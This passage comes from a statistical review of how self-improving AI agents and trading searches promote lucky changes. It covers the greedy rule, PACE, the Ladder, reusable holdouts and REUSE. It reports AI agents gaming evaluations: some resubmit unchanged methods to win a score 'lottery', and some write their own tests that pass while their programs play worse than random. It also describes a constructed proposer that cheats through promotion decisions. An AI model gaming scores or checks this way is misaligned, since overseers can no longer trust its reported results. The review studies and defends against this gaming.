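A strategy that fails such a test may still be good. The t-ratio grows only with the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data for its t-ratio to average 2. Even then, about half of such strategies would fall below 2 by chance. The next table shows how slowly evidence accumulates for a single strategy chosen in advance.

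| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the t-ratio averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance of significance | Chance of significance after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 87 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 98% |

Gencay's experiment with exchange-traded funds included a well-documented strategy that buys whatever has been rising. It earned 55% over nine years of fresh data, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but its t-ratio was only about 1.5. Gencay certifies a strategy only if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio on fresh data lies above zero, and this one's did not. Two passive portfolios passed: a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and a portfolio split equally among all 39 funds.

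Accepting any profitable strategy without the test would be worse. A portfolio with random weights earned 23% over the same nine years, and its Sharpe ratio of 0.55 was higher than the well-documented strategy's.

Very fast trading can avoid this problem when it earns small, frequent profits with little risk. A firm with a true Sharpe ratio of 4 would have an average t-ratio of 2 after three months. Slower strategies need decades of data, or many separate markets to test the same idea in.

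### Errors that counting cannot catch

All of these tests depend on the backtest measuring performance correctly. Gencay's planted strategy, which used future prices, passed the corrections for selection luck and had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 on the selection set and 51.5 on the later data. The later data could not expose the fault because the simulation leaked future prices in that period too. Gencay's searches keep out such strategies by barring the agent from selecting any feature that looks ahead.

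Gencay made the leak extreme on purpose, and anyone who saw a Sharpe ratio of 35 would suspect an error. Smaller leaks are more dangerous because they could make a weak strategy look attractive without producing an absurd result. For example, a backtest might use a company's quarterly profits starting on the last day of the quarter, although the company announced them a month later.

GPT-4.1 was trained on text written as late as 2024, which may have leaked information about what worked during part of Gencay's fresh period. Such a leak should have helped the model's strategies, so it cannot explain why the winner of the main search did so badly.

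The program that runs the backtest can also be wrong. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* ran 15 strategies through five programs. The results were identical without trading costs, but with high costs, the total returns of strategies that traded frequently differed by up to 3.71 percentage points between programs. The paper also found that Backtrader, a popular program, divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default. A fault like this makes frequent trading look too cheap in every trial, so a search will tend to favour strategies that trade too much, and a complete ledger of trials will not reveal the mistake.

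### A search that did improve results on new data

Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MadEvolve*, report a more encouraging experiment. Their system improves the code of a Bitcoin trading program. In each round, a language model rewrites part of an earlier version, using that version's score and some other successful versions as input. A simulation then measures the new version's profit after costs. The researchers held back nine months of data to test the results.

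The search worked best on the parts of the program that decide how much to hold and how to place orders. The versions it found were substantially better than handwritten ones, and the gains held up on new data. Performance fell between the selection set and new data, but by much less than multiple-testing theory predicts for a search that finds only lucky results. Price forecasts were harder to improve. Some of the gain persisted on new data, but the forecasts also showed signs of overfitting.

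This difference fits the shrinkage rule. Changing how a program places orders can have a large and immediate effect on profit, and every version trades on the same forecasts and prices, so much of the noise cancels when they are compared. By contrast, forecasts explain only a tiny part of price movements, and a new indicator often repeats information the program already has, so the true differences between these candidates are small compared with the noise.

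The most ambitious run, in which the system changed the forecasts and the trading rules together, had the highest Sharpe ratio on new data of any run, but also the largest loss of profit between the validation data and the test data. If one search raises profit from 10 to 14 on the selection set and to 13 on new data, and another raises it from 10 to 25 and 17, the second has overfitted more but still found the better program. A large gap is therefore a reason to distrust the reported gain, but it doesn't show that the search failed.

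Kvasiuk and colleagues tested their own system, and nine months of trading in one currency is a short trial. They warn that a search can exploit mistakes in the simulation. Large orders move prices against the trader, so if the simulation ignores this, the search will favour positions too large to trade at the assumed prices. They therefore subtracted the estimated cost of this effect from the program's profit. If that estimate is too low, the profit on the test data will be overstated as well, because the search and the test used the same simulation.

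## How often do self-improving agents keep changes that do not help?

According to Shawn, nearly all self-improving agents use the *greedy rule*, which promotes a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version on the selection set. A candidate can score higher by luck without being better, and the rule promotes it either way. In Shawn's main experiments, between 30% and 100% of the changes it promoted did not help.

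### How the greedy rule promotes noise

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the two get different results on six of the 40 tasks in the selection set. Either version is equally likely to win each of those six tasks, and the candidate scores higher if it wins at least four, which has a probability of 34%. A loop that tried 50 such candidates would therefore promote about 17.

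That count assumes that the incumbent's score varies by chance from round to round. An agent that always gives the same answers keeps the lucky score that got it promoted, so later candidates have a higher score to beat and promotions become rarer. With independent errors, 50 worthless candidates would then produce only about 3.5 promotions. But language models' output is usually partly random, so an agent's score varies even on the same tasks. If the loop rescores the incumbent every round, a lucky incumbent soon loses its advantage and promotions continue.

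Shawn compared the greedy rule with a stricter replacement, PACE, in the prompt-editing loop described earlier, using three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. In the first experiment, Shawn put a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so the proposer could make one real improvement by removing it. In the second, the agents' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available.

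| Experiment and model size | Greedy: promotions per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: accuracy change, in points | PACE: promotions per run | PACE: accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement planted, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Improvement planted, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| None available, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
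| None available, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| None available, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first experiment's figures are averages over five runs, and the second's over three. When an improvement was planted, PACE promoted only that change. The greedy rule also kept changes that did nothing or made the agent worse. With the larger model, these changes erased much of the gain in some runs, and the greedy rule's results varied so widely that Shawn does not treat the 20-point difference between the averages as reliable.

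In the second experiment, the false promotions did less damage than one might expect from their number. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing even though every change it kept was false. The middle agent lost 3.1 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 7 points between its runs. PACE made only one promotion across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and both promotions seem to have been false.

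False promotions include edits that change none of the agent's answers and so do no harm. However, 10% to 33% of promotions in the first experiment lowered accuracy. The greedy rule also made false promotions on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions, where no large improvement was available. It made 12 to 16 promotions per run on these, of which 67% to 93% were false.

The greedy rule does little harm when scores barely change. Shawn also ran the arithmetic task without a planted fault, where the prompt was already close to its best, and both rules promoted almost nothing. The agents' answers presumably did not vary randomly in those runs, since the greedy rule promoted many changes when answers did vary randomly.

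### Betting on each task

PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets:

1. The loop runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the loop ignores the task. Otherwise, one version has won.
3. The loop starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets a fixed share of it on the candidate each time. With a share of one half, the stake grows by 50% when the candidate wins and halves when it loses.
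4. The loop promotes the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false-promotion rate the developer will accept. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

With α = 0.05, the stake has to reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, and one with five losses needs 16.

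Statisticians call a stake of this kind an *e-process*. The loop can check the result after every task and stop at any time. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would produce more false positives, because each extra look at the data is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by luck.

The bets are safe because a worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever raising the stake to 20, however the loop decides when to stop. Such a candidate wins each deciding task with a probability of at most one half, so the bets are at best a fair game, and the average stake after any number of them is at most 1. If the loop stopped whenever the stake reached 20, and this happened in more than one comparison in twenty, those comparisons alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. This limit is known as Ville's inequality.

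Early stopping also let PACE score about 18% fewer problems than the greedy rule in the first experiment. However, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks made the same promotions as PACE when an improvement was planted, and almost as few when none was available. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from requiring strong evidence, which a developer can also do without betting.

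The drawback of PACE is that it misses small improvements. When Shawn planted a milder fault that lowered the agent's score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points on average. The greedy rule recovered all 18, although 17% of its promotions were harmful. PACE would miss smaller gains much more often. To be promoted, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a lead of 20 percentage points on 40 tasks. A candidate that is truly five points better, winning 10% of tasks and losing 5%, would have only about a 1% chance of promotion in one pass through the 40 tasks.

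More tasks would help that candidate, but not every candidate. With bets of one half, one loss cancels the gain from 1.7 wins, so the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the deciding tasks. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, yet it has less than a 50% chance of promotion however many tasks the loop runs. A developer who expects small gains should therefore make smaller bets.

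### Protection for each candidate or for the whole run

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 200 worthless candidates may make up to ten false promotions on average. The actual number is often lower, because few candidates face enough deciding tasks to build up a large stake by luck. A worthless candidate that differs from the incumbent on only ten tasks has to win the first eight, and the chance of that is 1 in 256.

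A developer could set a stricter standard and limit the probability of even one false promotion in the whole run. Shawn argues against this because the Bonferroni correction requires a number of tests fixed in advance, which an open-ended loop does not have, and makes each test so strict that the loop misses real gains.

A loop can avoid the first objection by allowing the first candidate an error rate of α/2, the second α/6 and the k-th α/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than α, however long the run lasts. But this schedule makes the second objection stronger. For 200 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the target stake from 20 to 4,000, which takes 21 straight wins. Under the open-ended schedule, the fiftieth candidate already needs 27. Few changes to a working agent could win that many tasks out of 40.

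Shawn also tried a more lenient method, which limits the share of promotions that are false over a stream of tests. With α set to 0.01, this method completely missed the planted improvement that PACE found. With only 20 tasks in the selection set, it kept a gain of 41 points, compared with 58 for PACE.

These results are good evidence against using run-wide corrections when the selection set has a few dozen tasks. With several thousand tasks, a lead of 21 would be less than one percentage point, so the correction would be much less of an obstacle. A developer who wants to claim that every promoted change helped still needs a run-wide guarantee, which PACE does not provide.

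The proof also assumes that a worthless candidate wins at most half of the deciding tasks. If a proposer has fitted its instructions to the selection set, the candidate could win more than half without being better in general. Shawn leaves this question to experiments, and the next section discusses it.

PACE has had only a small trial. Shawn, an independent researcher, tested it on one family of small models, in a loop built for the purpose.

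### What developers disclose

Four well-known systems differ in how much their developers disclose about losing candidates, and in whether anyone tested the winner on fresh tasks.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), also edits its own code but always starts from the best version so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs for mathematics and engineering. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that invent training methods to correct faults such as deception in other models.

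| System | Candidates tried | Check of the winner on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 for each benchmark | Yes, on a different benchmark |
| SICA | 15, with scores for every one | None in the main results |
| AlphaEvolve | No total in the descriptions of its loop | Depends on the problem |
| Automated alignment researchers | 1,601 in all, with roughly 150 behind a winner | Yes, on a hidden benchmark and in simulated conversations |

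The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was smaller when measured on more tasks. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose 24 points, from 14.0% for the original agent to 38.0% for the best one. On the full benchmark, it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, and even that gain includes the 50 tasks used to select the best agent. A single score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points here, so luck in selecting the best agent could easily explain the difference between the two gains.

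Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on a benchmark that its search had never used. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench's software repair tasks scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The improvements were clearly not all luck, but their size depended on the benchmark.

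Robeyns and colleagues report that the success rate of SICA, a self-improving coding agent, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks. They scored all 16 versions, including the original, on the same tasks, and 53% was the highest score, so luck probably inflated it. If every version had a true success rate of 17%, the highest score would average only about 26%, so selection luck alone cannot explain the gain. But the published scores of the last seven versions averaged about 45%, and one was only 27%. A figure in the forties is therefore probably a better estimate of the final agent's true success rate than 53%.

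Part of SICA's gain also came from working faster within each task's five-minute limit. Robeyns and colleagues note that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. The agent's problem-solving may therefore have improved less than the scores suggest.

AlphaEvolve is harder to judge because two descriptions of its loop leave out the number of candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the results. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the pool.

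For some mathematical problems, the number of failed attempts matters little. If AlphaEvolve finds an arrangement of points that beats the previous record, anyone can verify it, no matter how many attempts failed first. Selection luck matters when the score is a noisy measurement, such as how fast a program runs, or when the program has to work on inputs that the evaluator did not include.

Chen and colleagues are the most open about the problem. They compared the automated researchers' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, and the automated methods did better on all seven faults that the humans worked on. But Chen and colleagues point out that the automated result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore "biased upwards". The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

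The evidence from fresh tasks is better. For all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, the method with the highest selection score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods did nothing, ten successes out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. But beating the untrained model is a low bar, and we can't tell from this result how much of each measured gain was real. The best methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further test.

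A separate experiment lacked such a check. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The best attempt scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the released model's 72%, but its score was probably partly luck because the same audit was also used to select it.

Some agents knowingly exploited the effect. Chen and colleagues found 26 cases in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers excluded these cases from the results, but one of the resubmissions had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

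### Do evolved agents beat simple repetition?

A self-improving loop attempts each task many times, so even a real gain may come from the extra tries rather than from better design. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. A *harness* is everything around the language model, such as its prompts, tools and memory, and harness evolution is a loop that rewrites it.

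Wang and colleagues tested harness evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Across three language models, the unmodified agent solved an average of 67.6% of tasks in one attempt. After five rounds of evolution on the same tasks, the best harness solved 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, running the original agent five times solved 82.0% of tasks and harness evolution solved 79.0%.

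They then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving harnesses, ten for choosing the best one, and 34 fresh tasks for the final test. The chosen harnesses scored 1.2 points higher with one model, the same with another, and 1.4 points lower with the third. The average across the three models stayed at 63.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods overfit severely, but their results support only the weaker claim that five rounds of evolution produced no detectable improvement. The single-attempt gain on the original tasks was only about two points, so there was little gain to lose. The test used 34 fresh tasks, each worth almost three points, so it could easily miss a modest improvement.

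Harness evolution did much better in long computer games. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its harness. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Both methods had a budget of 2,000 actions, and Wang and colleagues reported the best score of each run for both, so picking the best does not obviously favour either method.

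These results are consistent with the failure on Terminal-Bench, because the agent adapted its harness to each game separately and the harness did not have to work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that games also leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback. In terms of the shrinkage rule, the true differences between harnesses were probably large compared with the noise.

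### When the agent writes its own tests

Other people chose the tasks for all of these systems. Some agents also write the tests that determine whether they keep their changes. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and its tests. The researchers measured the program's true performance in games that the model never saw.

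All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, and many scored close to 1. Yet 15 of them played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. Six of those 15 were playing Pong, where the worst possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7, so they were hardly worse than random. The other nine are stronger evidence that the tests were poor measures of how well the programs played. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently from the practice games, for example by sometimes repeating an action, which may explain part of the gap between test scores and play.

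Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests, but a separate program compares the candidate with the incumbent on hidden games. This program rejects a candidate that does clearly worse, and the agent sees only whether the candidate passed. SEAL promotes any change unless there is evidence of harm, whereas PACE requires strong evidence that the change helps. SEAL therefore lets useless changes through, but it should stop the agent from losing abilities it already has.

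In the game Breakout, with the same number of proposals for each method, agents without protection ended with an average score of 7.7, compared with 15.4 under SEAL. Agents that used only their own tests and returned to the previous version after a failure reached 13.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting changes and restoring the previous version, and SEAL's hidden games added little. The comparison covers only four models, so the value of the hidden games remains uncertain.

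Keeping the audit scores secret may matter more. When Guo and colleagues showed the agents their numerical scores on the hidden games, final performance was lower for five of six models and no better for the sixth. The averages come from three runs each and vary a great deal.

SEAL can also make false promotions. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the program's audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered its score in the separate final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates because none came close enough to 14.2 on the audit, so the agent kept the worse program.

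## Is counting enough when proposals depend on earlier scores?

Counting trials corrects for luck only if scores on the selection set don't influence which candidates the loop tries later. In most self-improving loops they do, because the proposer uses earlier scores to build on the candidates that did well. Scoring new candidates on a selection set whose earlier results shaped them is called *adaptive reuse*. It can inflate a score far more than the same number of unrelated trials would, and a correction based on the number of trials can fail to account for any of the difference.

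### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem with an attack on a machine-learning competition. The organiser publishes questions, keeps the answers secret and scores every answer sheet that a contestant submits. Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes/no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the answers does the following:

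1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing coins, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half. A sheet that scored 49% becomes one that would score 51%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now give, and submit the result as a final sheet.

The final sheet scores about 65.5% on the 4,000 questions. It would score 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned nothing that applies to them.

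The 65.5% comes from adding up many tiny advantages:

1. The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 percentage points. A normal draw lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean on average. After the reversals, the average sheet is therefore right on 50.63% of the questions.
2. On any one question, the number of correct votes among the 1,000 sheets then averages 506.3, with a standard deviation of 15.8.
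3. The majority is right if there are more than 500 correct votes. That is 0.40 standard deviations below the average, so the probability is Φ(0.40), or 0.655.

The best single sheet does much worse, scoring about 52.6%. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, and multiplying that by the standard deviation of 0.79 points gives a gain of 2.6 points over 50%.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
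|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Submitting more sheets barely raises the best single score, while the vote's advantage at first grows with the square root of the number of sheets. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 sheets in the vote and gives a score of about 61%.

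A complete trial ledger would not expose the attack. It would list 1,001 trials with accurate scores, and a reader who applied the usual correction would expect luck to produce a best score of about 52.6%. The final sheet's score is almost 20 standard errors above 50%, so it would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests.

A developer can do something similar by accident. If a proposer keeps every instruction that seemed to raise the score and merges them into one prompt, the merged prompt accumulates their chance gains. The effect should usually be weaker, because an instruction can't change one answer at a time, as an answer sheet can.

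### Counting the candidates that might have existed

In ordinary repeated testing, the tester could list every candidate before seeing any scores. The contestant's final sheet can't be listed this way because it depends on which of the 1,000 random sheets scored above half. Each sheet either does or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of outcomes, each with its own final sheet. Any one of those final sheets, fixed in advance, would be an ordinary random guess. But the scores depend on the hidden answers, and the procedure uses the scores to pick a final sheet that fits those answers.

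A valid correction therefore has to cover every candidate the procedure could have produced. The rough formula for the largest of N draws, √(2 ln N), gives 37 standard errors for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sheets, or about 29 points. Luck could then explain any score up to about 79%, so 65.5% is no longer surprising.

The attack uses only one bit from each score, whether it was above half, so rounding the scores or hiding the decimals does little to stop it. Making one of the two outcomes rare helps much more. Suppose the organiser reports only whether a sheet passed a high threshold, and closes the competition after three passes. There are about 167 million possible sequences of 1,000 results with at most three passes, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The same formula then gives a limit of about 55%.

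### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 protect a reused test set by limiting what the analyst learns from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed the reusable holdout. The analyst can study one dataset freely but can reach a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the score on both datasets.
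2. If the scores are close, it returns the score on the open dataset. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, such as one point, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. This idea comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any single example can influence the output. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual examples can't fit a candidate to them.

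With enough data, Thresholdout can check a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them overfit the open dataset. But if an analyst wants 1,000 answers, all within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, and allows for ten overfitted candidates, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 69 million examples. They chose the theorem's constants to keep the proof simple, so this is an upper limit on what the method needs, but it is far more than most agent benchmarks contain.

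The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, as in the example with three passes.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. For real competitions, they recommend a version in which the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Two random sheets disagree on about half of the questions, so in the attack this margin is about 1.1 points. Very few of the 1,000 sheets would beat the previous best by that much, and the contestant would learn almost nothing about the rest.

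In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the ordinary leaderboard became steadily less accurate as the attack went on. The Ladder's error stayed no larger than chance would produce among the same number of unrelated random sheets, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder. They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions, and the top ten hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants but doesn't test whether it reduces overfitting.

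The Ladder's proven guarantee is much weaker than its performance in the simulations. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the theorem allows an error of more than 20 points. The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder keeps the best published score close to the truth, but it doesn't ensure that each new record in a self-improving loop is a real improvement. Its margin corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 15% for a single comparison, with no correction for the number of comparisons. A developer who wants to trust every promotion needs a stricter rule.

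### One error budget for a whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of even one false promotion in an entire run. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and divide one error budget among all the loop's tests. Failed tests also use up the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

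A developer who fixes the maximum number of tests in advance can divide the budget equally among them, as in a Bonferroni correction. Otherwise, the developer can give the k-th test 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, following the open-ended schedule described earlier.

Wu and colleagues deal with adaptive reuse by requiring new data. The proposer can use development data without limit, but once it selects a candidate, the loop freezes that candidate and draws a fresh sample for the test. The candidate can't have been fitted to a sample drawn after it was frozen, so counting the tests is enough.

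They demonstrated this on an image classifier. The first candidate was about 12 points more accurate than the original on 25,000 fresh draws, and the loop promoted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data but nothing on the fresh draws, and the loop rejected it. Both samples came from the same pool of about 50,000 images, so the guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool.

A budget for the whole run makes small improvements hard to detect. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs contained a false promotion when each test had its own 5% limit, compared with 0.2% or less under a shared budget. But almost all of the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also rejected some useful changes, so the final systems were slightly worse. In one setting, runs with the shared budget made an average of 5.0 useful promotions instead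 of 5.4 and needed about 20% more test data.

### REUSE counts the possible histories

A developer with only one selection set can't draw fresh data for every test. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for this case. It combines a budget for the whole run with very limited feedback, and works as follows:

1. The proposer writes up to K candidates, using development data and the record of earlier promotions. It never sees a score from the selection set.
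2. The loop runs each candidate and the incumbent on the whole selection set, and counts the tasks on which only one of them succeeds.
3. It computes the probability that a fair coin would give the candidate at least that many wins.
4. If this probability is below a threshold for one or more candidates, the loop promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer learns which candidate was promoted, or that all were rejected.

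The selection set can influence later candidates only through these decisions. For any particular history of decisions, the next candidates are the same whatever the selection set contains, so an ordinary test of them is valid. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the error budget over every history that could have occurred. In round t, after p promotions, each candidate receives

δ = α × w_t × v_p / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1))

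- α is the budget for the whole run, here 0.05.
- w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) divides the budget among the rounds by the same open-ended schedule, so the shares never add up to more than 1.
- v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divides it in the same way among the possible numbers of earlier promotions.
- C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion.
- K^(p+1) contains a factor of K for each earlier promotion, since any of the K candidates might have won that round, and another factor of K for the candidates in the current round.

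For a given round and number of promotions, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) possible comparisons. Giving each one δ uses α × w_t × v_p in total, and the sum over all rounds and promotion counts is at most α. Therefore, with a probability of at least 95%, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

The next table shows two worked cases with K = 8. Half of δ goes to the promotion test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. The last row assumes a selection set of 2,000 tasks, with the two versions getting different results on 200 of them.

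| | Round 1 | Round 100, after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| w_t | 1/2 | 1/10,100 |
| v_p | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| C(t − 1, p) | 1 | 156,849 |
| K^(p+1) | 8 | 4,096 |
| δ | 0.0016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Wins needed if there are no losses | 11 | 53 |
| Lead needed, in percentage points | 2.3 | 5.7 |

The threshold falls by a factor of about four trillion, but a candidate needs a lead only two and a half times as large, because the chance of getting a lead by luck drops steeply as the lead grows.

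Most of the fall in δ comes from the three promotions. If the loop had rejected every proposal in the first 99 rounds, δ would still be about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A promotion is rare, so it gives the proposer more information about the selection set than a rejection, which is expected and reveals little.

Sun and colleagues prove that some of this strictness is unavoidable, at least for a broad class of similar rules. They construct a proposer that cheats using only the promotion decisions. It attaches a worthless random tweak to a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the tweak happens to suit the selection set. Each promotion therefore identifies a lucky tweak. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the lucky tweaks into one candidate that passes with no real improvement. This is the majority vote again, and a rule can block it only by requiring more evidence as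 promotions accumulate.

The guarantee depends on keeping the selection set hidden. If a developer looks at the scores and then adjusts the proposer's instructions, or if the language model's training data included the tasks, the histories no longer account for all the information available to the search.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with several other rules in the forest-cover loop described at the start. The table lists that loop's greedy rule as best-of-K. They ran each rule 30 times with a selection set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000, and used 50,000 other examples to check whether each promotion was real. The "PACE-style" rule in the table applies an ordinary paired test to each candidate at the 5% level, without PACE's betting. The Bonferroni rule divides 5% by 1,600, the number of possible comparisons in 200 rounds of eight candidates.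 This rule reuses the selection set, although Wu and colleagues require fresh data.

| Rule | False promotions out of all promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain in points, 2,000 examples | False promotions out of all promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain in points, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
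| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, REUSE made no false promotions and still matched the gain of best-of-K. But the Bonferroni rule also made none, even though its proposer saw scores from the selection set and the rule doesn't account for adaptive reuse. So this experiment gives no evidence that adaptive reuse caused errors that counting the comparisons would have missed.

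It can't confirm REUSE's 5% limit either, so the evidence for that limit is the proof. Even if 10% of all runs contained a false promotion, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 runs.

REUSE also gives a guaranteed minimum for the total gain, without any fresh test data. When Sun and colleagues compared the final program directly with the original on the selection set, this minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 points with 10,000. The real gains were about 7 points, and the minimum did not exceed the real gain in any of the 60 runs.

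### Why REUSE gained more than Bonferroni

With 2,000 examples, REUSE gained three times as much as the Bonferroni rule. This is odd because by round 100, REUSE's formula gives a threshold far below Bonferroni's fixed 0.00003, so REUSE should reject more proposals.

The explanation is in the appendix, which shows that the two rules screened their candidates differently. REUSE's proposer worked on a draft, which it could improve using 20,000 development examples. A draft reached the selection set only if it did better on those examples by at least 1.645 standard errors. The proposers for the other rules also saw development scores, but their candidates went to the selection set without any such screening. Sun and colleagues never describe the draft procedure in one place, so readers have to piece it together from several tables.

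Drafting helps partly by letting small improvements accumulate before the test. REUSE's promotions were worth 2.2 points each on average, compared with 0.5 for best-of-K. Suppose a candidate is half a point better than the incumbent and the two differ on 100 of the 2,000 examples. The candidate would lead by about ten examples, but the Bonferroni rule requires a lead of 42. A loop that tests each edit separately will nearly always discard such an improvement, while a draft can keep it and add others.

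Drafting also reduces the number of tests. In a follow-up with ten new runs, REUSE used the selection set about 4.3 times per run. The t in the formula counts only these uses, so most of the runs never came near the threshold for round 100.

The thresholds get stricter as K grows, and the paper doesn't state which K the main experiment used. The theorem allows K = 1 if the development data have already narrowed the choice to a single candidate. The threshold for a fourth test after three promotions would then be 0.00006, which is more lenient than Bonferroni's. With K = 8, it would be about 0.00000002, which is much stricter.

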